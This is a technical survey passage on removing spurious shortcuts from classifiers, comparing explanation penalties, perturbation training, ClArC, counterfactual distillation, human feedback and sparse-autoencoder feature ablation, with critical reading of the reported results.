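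### Changing the masked features during training

Heo and colleagues therefore dropped the explanation from the loss. Their alternative changes the masked features and requires the model to keep giving the correct label. For one example, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y), over all ε with every |ε_d| ≤ κ

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, κ is the largest allowed change and α is now the weight of the second term. At x = (1, 1) with κ = 1, the worst change for the model with weights (1, 3) is to set the tag to zero. Its score falls to 1 and its loss rises from 0.018 to 0.313, while the loss of the model with weights (4, 0) stays at 0.018.

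The size of κ matters. For the curve g, a change from 0 to 1 shows the full effect of the tag, but a change from 0 to 0.1 moves the score by only 0.028.

Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so the researchers tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random changes. Another searches for a harmful change by following the gradient for several steps. The third passes a range of possible inputs through the network to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the loss, but this method works poorly with large networks.

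These methods have trouble when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with D irrelevant features that all equal the label and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant features, the best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K) and each irrelevant one 1/(D + K).

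If K = 10 and there is one irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91. With 392 irrelevant pixels, half of an MNIST image, the weight falls to 10/402, or about 0.02. The noise averages out over so many copies of the label, so the irrelevant pixels still predict the label very well as a group. This calculation covers only random changes, but searching for the worst change also gets harder as the number of irrelevant features grows.

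### How the methods compared

Heo and colleagues built a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a decoy that reveals the label fills half the image and can be on either side of the digit. They also used the ISIC skin images and photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves, where the background was the spurious feature. The table gives each model's percent accuracy on its worst group. The groups were classes for the digits and leaves, and combinations of diagnosis and patch for the skin images.

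| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Guaranteed limit | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search + gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
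| Guaranteed limit + gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On the decoy digits, combining the two approaches worked far better than either alone, and the networks' gradients may explain why. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit. The penalty had shrunk the response to everything, much like dividing the weights (1, 3) by ten. With the guaranteed limit, the decoy's gradient was 6.7, but that was only 5% as large as the digit's. The limit had preserved the response to the digit without fully suppressing the response to the decoy.

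The researchers chose the settings λ₁ and κ for this test using validation images whose decoys did not match the digits. A developer who knows the shortcut might be able to make such images, but one who doesn't would have to choose the settings some other way.

The leaf results also show clear gains. The test images had a uniform background, so any method that made the network ignore the background would have scored better on them.

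The skin results are less certain. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation was 7.4 points for the gradient penalty. That penalty raised average accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Networks trained with the better methods still relied on the patch to some extent. Painting over the patches in benign images lowered accuracy on those images from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained by searching for the worst change, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the network trained with the guaranteed limit and the gradient penalty.

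A more elaborate explanation is not necessarily a better training signal. Penalizing contextual decomposition did no better than training on labels alone on the digits and leaves, contrary to the results of Rieger and colleagues. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the larger decoy and to their use of smaller networks without pretraining. On the decoy digits, penalizing Integrated Gradients gave an average accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 72.5% for plain gradients.

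Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the gradient in the loss but looked for it in more places. Their method, R4, penalizes the largest masked gradient anywhere within a set distance of the training example:

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

For the curve g, the gradient is 0 at x₂ = 0 but 1.5 at x₂ = 0.5, so a search that reaches the midpoint detects the tag's influence. The exact maximum is again too hard to compute, so the researchers approximate it in much the same three ways. They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut effectively.

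### Training the model on what is relevant

A penalty on irrelevant features does not specify which features a model should use instead. A model that ignores its input completely has a penalty of zero. Tao and Shokri argue that this limits the approach, and that the cross-entropy and the penalty can push the parameters in opposite directions. They trained networks on 100 drawings of triangles pointing up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of such triangles. Accuracy was 67.3% with labels alone and 60.5% with the gradient penalty.

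The paper's own method reached 85.5%. It alternates between training on the labels and training an added layer so that the network's internal features for the whole image resemble those for the relevant part. This test measures how well a method learns from a small dataset, not whether it removes a planted shortcut, so the result doesn't contradict those on Decoy MNIST.

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines four objectives, some of which use the relevant features directly, to train models that answer questions about images. It uses human annotations of which objects matter to each question. The same objectives apply to the two-feature example, and the table shows their values at x = (1, 1), with feature 2 masked and removed features set to zero. Lower values are better for every objective except alignment.

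| Objective | What training encourages | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The correct label when only relevant features remain | 0.313 | 0.018 |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes when only irrelevant features remain | 0.855 | 0 |
| Invariance | No importance for irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.949 | 0 |
| Alignment | An explanation similar to the human annotation | 0.316 | 1 |

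Sufficiency is the cross-entropy on the edited input (1, 0). Uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the input (0, 1) are from an even split. With weights (1, 3), the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.953 on this input, which contains only the tag. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the model's explanation and the annotation, which is (1, 0) here.

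Invariance scales the whole explanation to length 1, then adds up the absolute importance of the irrelevant features. With the original penalty, a model could lower its score by becoming less sensitive to every feature, but the scaling prevents this. For example, if the second feature is irrelevant, the weights (1, 3) and (0.1, 0.3) both score 0.949.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the training inputs without computing an explanation, while alignment and one form of invariance constrain the explanation. Ying and colleagues also defined a form of invariance that changes the inputs. It puts some irrelevant features back and requires the output to stay the same, but it did worse in their trials. For the objectives that need an explanation, plain gradients worked better than the alternatives they tried, including a version of SHAP. Heo and colleagues' perturbation training changes the inputs,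 while contextual decomposition penalties and R4 constrain the explanation.

The combined method improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test sets, but that does not show how much the explanations contributed. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared the objectives separately on planted shortcuts. Objectives that change the inputs raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, while those that constrain the explanation raised it by at most 1.6.

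## How else are explanations used to repair a classifier?

An explanation penalty needs someone who already knows the shortcut and can mark it in the training images. With other repairs, people help in different ways, such as interpreting groups of similar saliency maps or judging edited images.

### Sorting saliency maps into groups

A developer can't look through saliency maps for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that a person only has to interpret a few groups. If a model recognizes some horses by the animal and others by a copyright tag, the maps for the two sets of photographs should look different. The procedure has four steps:

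1. Compute a map for every image in a class and shrink the maps to a low resolution.
2. Score the similarity of each pair of maps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²). Identical maps score 1, and σ controls how quickly the score falls as maps diverge.
3. Link each map to its most similar neighbors, and use the eigenvectors of a matrix of these links to give each map a few coordinates. Maps with many strong links between them end up close together.
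4. Find the clusters, then look at examples from each to work out which rule the model is using.

On the horse photographs, SpRAy produced four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags in portrait photographs, and tags in landscape photographs. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses. One cluster of airplane maps highlighted the image borders, where the software had added padding, mostly plain blue, to make the photographs square. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

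SpRAy groups images by their explanations, and a person has to decide which groups reflect a legitimate rule. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes a medical use of the same steps. SpRAy doesn't repair the classifier, but it can label which images contain the spurious feature, and several repair methods need those labels.

### Removing a direction from the network's activity

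Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use such labels to locate the spurious feature inside the network. They call their family of methods Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The developer supplies images with and without the feature and records the network's activations at one layer. The feature is then located as the direction that separates the two sets of activations, the same kind of direction that TCAV uses. Nobody has to mark pixels, so the method can also handle a feature such as color, which isn't confined to one part of the image.

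The tagged and untagged images should all come from one class. If the tagged X-rays were all pre-puberty and the untagged ones all adult, the direction would reflect differences in the bones as well as the tag. The method of estimating the direction matters too. One option is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and another is to take the difference between their average activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that corrections based on the difference in averages consistently left networks less sensitive to the artifact than corrections based on a linear classifier.

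Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) adds a step to the trained network that replaces each activation vector a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the artifact. Afterwards, every image has the same component along v as the average clean image.

Suppose a layer has two units, one for the bones and one for the tag, and the model's score is a₁ + 3a₂. With v = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0), a tagged image with activations (1, 1) becomes (1, 0). Its score falls from 4 to 1, which is the score of an untagged image with the same bones.

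Suppose the estimate of v is wrong, at (0.6, 0.8). The correction then changes an untagged image's activations from (0, 0) to (0.36, 0.48), which raises its score from 0 to 1.8. Another untagged image, with activations (1, 0), keeps its score of 1, so the correction has reversed the order of the two images.

Two variants retrain the network. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) takes z from images with the artifact, so every image appears to have the artifact, which then no longer helps tell the classes apart. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from *From Hope to Safety* (2023), penalizes the squared slope of the model's output along v. In the example, the penalty is 3² = 9 with the correct direction. With the wrong direction, even a model that ignores the tag and scores images as 4a₁ gets a penalty of 2.4² = 5.76. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) applied a similar idea to influence methods,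 penalizing a text model when training examples with and without the spurious feature differed in influence.

Since P-ClArC changes every image, it can lower accuracy on clean ones. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) tested both original methods on planted patterns. A-ClArC reduced reliance on the patterns but lowered accuracy on images with and without them. P-ClArC further narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups, but accuracy on clean images fell to "unacceptable levels". The paper proposes a rival method, so its authors had less reason to find the best settings for ClArC. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) tries to limit the damage by applying the projection only to inputs that meet a chosen condition.

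### Turning explanations into training images

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses explanations as new training data. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) extended it.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize smiles from the boldness of a watermark. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to a photograph of an unsmiling person that switches the classifier's prediction to "smiling". A teacher compares the two versions. If only the watermark has become bolder, the person still isn't smiling, so the edited photograph is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". If the person is now smiling, the teacher discards the edited photograph. The developer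 then retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset and can repeat the process.

The teacher judges what the edited image shows without having to name the shortcut, so CFKD could in principle repair an unknown one. CFKD also works when the training data contain no unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, because it creates them. The developer decides when to stop by tracking the share of edited images in which the teacher agrees that the class really changed.

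The repair depends heavily on the quality of the generator, not only on the teacher's knowledge. On Squares, a set of computer-generated images, the repaired classifier's accuracy was 94.5% with Bender and colleagues' preferred generator and 88.1% with another, FastDiME. With two others, it stayed at 51.1%, the same as before the repair.

With a random teacher, which kept or discarded images by chance, the classifier did no better than guessing. This shows that the teacher's judgments matter, but it is a harsh control because the random teacher also adds mislabeled images.

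In most of these experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, rather than a person. Anyone who had such data could train the final classifier on it directly. The results therefore show what CFKD can do with a reliable teacher, but not how much human work it would take. A human teacher also improved the classifier on Squares, where the task is only to judge the brightness of a square. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a faster generator and allows groups prepared in advance to replace the teacher.

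### Asking people to correct explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the model's explanations during training. The system picks some examples and shows the model's predictions, along with explanations that direct the user's attention. The user draws on their own knowledge of what is relevant to mark what the model should not have used. The system then updates the model, and the cycle repeats. The update can use an explanation penalty, or it can add copies of the images to the training data with the marked parts replaced by noise.

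*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) lets users correct a text classifier by clicking on highlighted words to indicate whether it should rely on them more or less. Two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text this way, compared with 110 seconds to mark the relevant words from scratch.

To test accuracy, Lee and colleagues used existing annotations to simulate user feedback. For a model trained on short movie-review sentences, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.5% on a separate set of movie reviews but fell from 89.1% to 88.4% on Amazon reviews. In a test on hate speech, the simulated feedback was to ignore the names of social groups. Accuracy on one outside dataset then ranged from 59.3% to 67.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 64.5% without feedback.

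Real users might also give worse feedback because of the order in which they see examples. Someone who sees many good explanations early may start to accept bad ones. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 713 people (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, AAAI 2026). Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control its mistakes.

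In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the box was correct on 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The quality of the feedback hardly differed between groups. Participants' boxes covered an average of 76% of the true face area in the rising and falling groups and 75% in the constant group. Average trust ratings were between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

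The order in which participants saw the classifier's mistakes had, at its clearest, a small effect. When the classifier's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, participants' own boxes overlapped with it by 19% in the group that saw most of the mistakes early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Seeing mistakes early seems to have made people slightly less willing to follow the classifier when they were unsure.

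In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had learned from their feedback between the sessions. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone. In that session, participants' boxes covered 78% of the face in all three groups, and neither trust nor agreement with the classifier differed significantly between groups.

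These results suggest that order isn't a serious obstacle, at least when users know what a correct explanation looks like. Participants were told that the box should enclose the face, so the study doesn't show whether a run of sensible maps would make people overlook an unknown shortcut. Difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, coverage was 88% on easy photographs and 62% on hard ones, so a system that learned from this feedback would often get imprecise masks. No real model learned from the corrections, so the study doesn't show how much imprecise masks would harm a repair.

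### A comparison on small, biased datasets

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with two repairs that don't use explanations. Both need *group labels*, which record each image's class and whether it has the spurious feature.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. Last-layer retraining, also called Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the network has learned the relevant features but gives them too little weight. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), Group DRO needs group labels for the training data, while last-layer retraining needs them for validation data. The paper calls simply balancing the data a strong baseline but leaves it out of the comparison.

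The comparison used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Color cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Is the rat ovarian follicle at an early or a growing stage? | Size of the follicle |

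For each of the first four, the researchers made two versions with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The correlation in the follicle data was natural, and the smallest group had 117 of the 1,507 images.

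The researchers measured average group accuracy, which counts all four groups equally. Before any repair, the classifier for symmetric Squares had a validation accuracy of 97.5%, but its average group accuracy on the test data was 51.1%. These are the test results in percent when the methods that need group labels received the true ones:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
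|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
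| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 |

An explanation-based method did best on eight of the nine datasets, and CFKD did best on six. But CFKD did not improve the average on asymmetric Camelyon17, where accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers inspected the edited tissue images and could not tell what had gone wrong. On the follicle dataset, CFKD's lead over last-layer retraining is too small to show that it is better, because the smallest group has about 12 test images and one image changes the average by about 2 points.

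The setup also put the two baselines at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining normally uses images that the network has not trained on. Here it had to reuse training images, only 32 on most datasets, and the classifier usually got all of them right already, which left almost no errors to learn from. On the follicles, where it had 372 images and the classifier still misclassified some, last-layer retraining came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here the researchers applied it to a finished one. They chose this setup so that every method would repair the same classifier with the same data, although CFKD also used an oracle that had learned from balanced data.

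### When SpRAy has to supply the labels

Developers rarely have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Each cell shows the average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy's:

| Dataset | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
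| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares, where the spurious feature is simple and fills most of the image. For symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces it assigned to the bold-watermark group belonged there. For Blond, the clusters often followed background color instead of gender, and for symmetric Camelyon17 they followed a black bar that covered part of some images. The researchers count these as failures to find the intended feature. The classifiers may have used the background or the bar, but nobody tested this.

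Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. This makes it a weaker test of finding unknown shortcuts than the airplane example.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

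Some scores in the table rose when the labels got worse, which suggests chance played a large part. The researchers used average group accuracy on the validation data to choose settings for every method except CFKD. If a rare group has two validation images, classifying one more correctly raises that average by 12.5 points.

A bad model can easily score well on a rare group by chance. If a model misclassifies 90% of the group, it has a 1% chance of getting both validation images right, so a search through 200 equally bad models would turn up two, on average, that look perfect on that group. RR-ClArC is especially vulnerable because it has many settings to search through. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of its 20 top-ranked models would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but a much worse one had a higher validation score.

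CFKD avoids this problem because it relies on the teacher's judgments. But it generated four edited images for each original, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images for each of the smaller datasets.

### How independent is the evidence?

Delzer and Bender are also the first two authors on the 2025 paper about CFKD, the winning method, and their comparison appears to reuse results from that paper. On the five datasets that both papers use, the scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical to the first decimal place, but four of the five scores for last-layer retraining differ. On the follicles, last-layer retraining rose from 73.3% in the CFKD paper to 82.7% in the comparison, which removed most of CFKD's lead. The uncorrected follicle classifier also rose from 65.9% to 72.5% while CFKD's score stayed at 83.9%, so CFKD's apparent gain shrank from 18.0 to 11.4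 points.

The comparison is therefore useful for its detailed account of what went wrong with each method, but confirming that CFKD is the best would take a test by researchers who did not help develop it.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) offers some outside support for retraining on edited images. The researchers trained classifiers on X-rays in which the camera view was a shortcut, then added copies with the view changed. Compared with two other ways of doubling the dataset, this reduced the classifiers' reliance on the view without making them less accurate. The result held on images from a separate generator, so the classifiers had not just adapted to the first generator's images. But the researchers already knew the shortcut and edited it directly, so the study doesn't test whether explanations of a classifier can supply the right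 edits.

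## Can a model's internal features be used to find and remove a spurious cue?

ClArC removes a direction from a network's activity, but the developer needs labeled examples of the spurious feature to find that direction. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions without such labels. A developer could look through the ones a classifier depends on and switch off those unrelated to the task. In principle, this could remove a cue that nobody had suspected.

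### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer of a larger model. It rewrites each activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is that feature's activity on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalizes both the error and the total activity, so most of the fᵢ are zero on any one input. People or language models then label the features. *Ablating* a feature means setting its activity to zero and running the rest of the model on the result.

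Suppose a biography activates a "female pronouns" feature at 3 and a "hospitals" feature at 1. If each unit of the pronoun feature raises the score for "nurse" by 1 and each unit of the hospital feature raises it by 2, the two features add 3 + 2 = 5 to the score. Ablating the pronoun feature leaves the 2 from hospitals. But if the autoencoder had learned one feature for both pronouns and hospitals, ablating it would also remove information the classifier needs.

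### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a repair of this kind called SHIFT. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The balanced test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Reweighting the groups can't remove the correlation because two of the four groups have no training examples.

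The procedure had five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using the confounded biographies.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67 features.
3. Read the passages that activate each feature most, look at which words the feature makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
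4. Ablate those 55 features.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same confounded biographies with the features still ablated.

Rerunning the model for every feature in step 2 would be slow, so the researchers instead computed gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value, much as Integrated Gradients does for pixels.

The table shows percentages on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50%.

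| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

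The concept bottleneck classifies a biography from its similarity to a list of concepts. SHIFT did better than the concept bottleneck and, after retraining, nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining helped even though the biographies were still confounded, presumably because the ablation had left the classifier little gender information to learn from.

The comparison with neurons suggests that the autoencoder mattered. Marks and colleagues could not apply SHIFT to individual neurons because they found almost none interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, the classifier still depended heavily on gender.

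SHIFT is presented as working without anyone knowing the unintended signal in advance. However, the researchers who judged the features had also set up the confounding, so they knew gender was the problem. It is easier to recognize a feature about gender than to decide whether an unfamiliar feature should matter for a profession. The experiment shows that SHIFT can remove a known shortcut, but it is weak evidence that SHIFT can remove an unknown one.

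It is also unclear how much the individual judgments contributed. The researchers removed 55 of 67 features, and any other choice of 55 would include at least 43 of them. A random choice might therefore also remove much of the gender information, though it would probably remove some of the 12 features they kept. They did not include a random choice as a control in their main comparisons.

### Deleting the words instead

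Marks later reported that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training a classifier on the remaining text is competitive with SHIFT on this task. This much simpler repair needs neither an autoencoder nor an explanation of the classifier.

The result doesn't contradict the accuracies in the table, but it changes what they are evidence for. If the 55 features mostly responded to words such as "she" and "his", ablating them would have much the same effect as deleting those words, and SHIFT would just be a complicated way to edit the text. Marks accepts that this is possible until someone finds a task on which SHIFT succeeds and word deletion fails.

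Such a task would need a cue that a short list of words can't capture. For example, the professors' biographies might all be in a formal style and the nurses' in a casual one. A developer couldn't remove the style by deleting words, but an autoencoder might have features for it. The developer would still have to recognize those features, which could be harder than recognizing a feature for female pronouns.

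*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new way of choosing features on the same biographies. Its comparisons include SHIFT, the concept bottleneck and a linear probe on the autoencoder's features, but not word deletion, so an improvement over those methods would not show that the task requires internal features.

### Scoring the removal automatically

Having people judge features is slow, so researchers have turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) starts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and trains it on confounded data. The test ablates a set of features and measures the probe's accuracy on the intended task:

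score = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base and A_ablated are the probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. Suppose these are 0.62, 0.80 and 0.92. The score is then (0.80 − 0.62)/(0.92 − 0.62) = 0.60, so the ablation achieved 60% of the possible improvement. SHIFT without retraining raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%. By the same formula, SHIFT would score about 0.86.

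The score becomes unstable when the oracle's accuracy is only slightly higher than the base accuracy. If the base accuracy were 0.90 and the oracle's were 0.92, a gain of one percentage point would give a score of 0.50.

In one version of the test, a language model judges which features are relevant. Another version trains a second probe to predict the spurious label, such as gender, and ablates the features that contribute most to that probe. This second version is easy to run and repeat, but it no longer tests whether anyone can understand the features. A feature can have a strong effect on the gender probe even if a reader can't make sense of the passages that activate it most strongly.

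The second probe also needs gender labels, so the developer must already know about the shortcut. With those labels, the developer could instead balance the groups by collecting or reweighting data, for example. A feature that helps predict gender may also help predict the profession. In the SHIFT experiment, choosing features by their effect on gender accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for human judgment. A person could also consider whether a feature was relevant to the job.

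*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, one of which tests how well an autoencoder isolates the spurious information in a few features. For this test, the paper focused on ablating 20 features, a number that a person could realistically inspect.

On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together, did best on this test. The original autoencoder design, which uses ReLU units and a penalty on total activity, did worse than all the newer ones. The Matryoshka autoencoder did not have the lowest reconstruction error, so reproducing activations more accurately does not necessarily make an autoencoder better for removing a cue.

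Making the autoencoder larger often made removal worse. When the researchers ablated a fixed number of features, the score fell for most designs as the autoencoder grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The decline persisted when they varied the number ablated, so removing a smaller share of the features doesn't fully explain it. Another likely reason is that a large autoencoder splits a concept into many narrow features. For example, it might learn separate features for "she" at the start of a sentence and "her" before a noun, rather than one for all female pronouns.

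The Matryoshka design's advantage on this test did not appear on Pythia-160M, a smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues note that baseline methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. An autoencoder can get a high removal score without beating a simpler repair, so a high score does not mean a developer should use the autoencoder.

### Backgrounds, blond hair and graffiti

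Image cues such as the background have no equivalent of a list of gendered words. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested two such cues on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds when the background is misleading. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to classify gender and the spurious feature is blond hair.

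The researchers divided the training images by whether they had the spurious cue. They selected the autoencoder features whose average activity was higher on images with the cue by at least some threshold, which they chose on validation data. They then ablated those features at one layer at a time. The method needs labels for the hair color or background, so it is meant for shortcuts that are already known.

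They also ablated random features and, separately, neurons chosen in the same way. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy at any layer, in percent. In the strict setting, they chose thresholds that improved both overall and worst-group accuracy, while in the relaxed setting they allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

| Dataset and setting | No repair | Chosen features | Random features | Chosen neurons |
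|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8 | 81.1 | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8 | 86.7 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4 | 36.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

Removing the chosen features worked better than both controls, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the network. But the random control is easy to beat. With the standard autoencoders, only around 1% of the 49,152 features are active on a typical image patch, so removing random ones may change very little. Removing unrelated features that are equally active would be a better control.

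The gains in the strict setting are also small. The CelebA accuracies change in steps of about 0.56 points, which suggests that the worst group has 180 images, so the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% would be six images. On Waterbirds, most layers showed no improvement in this setting. Even with the best result in the relaxed setting, the classifier was wrong on almost two-thirds of the hardest group, while random guessing would be wrong on half.

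*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a stronger result with fewer edits. The researchers studied seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had linked to spurious cues, such as freight cars, which often have graffiti. For each class, they took one image containing the cue, traced which of the model's learned features led to its prediction, and had a person identify the spurious one. They then ablated only that feature.

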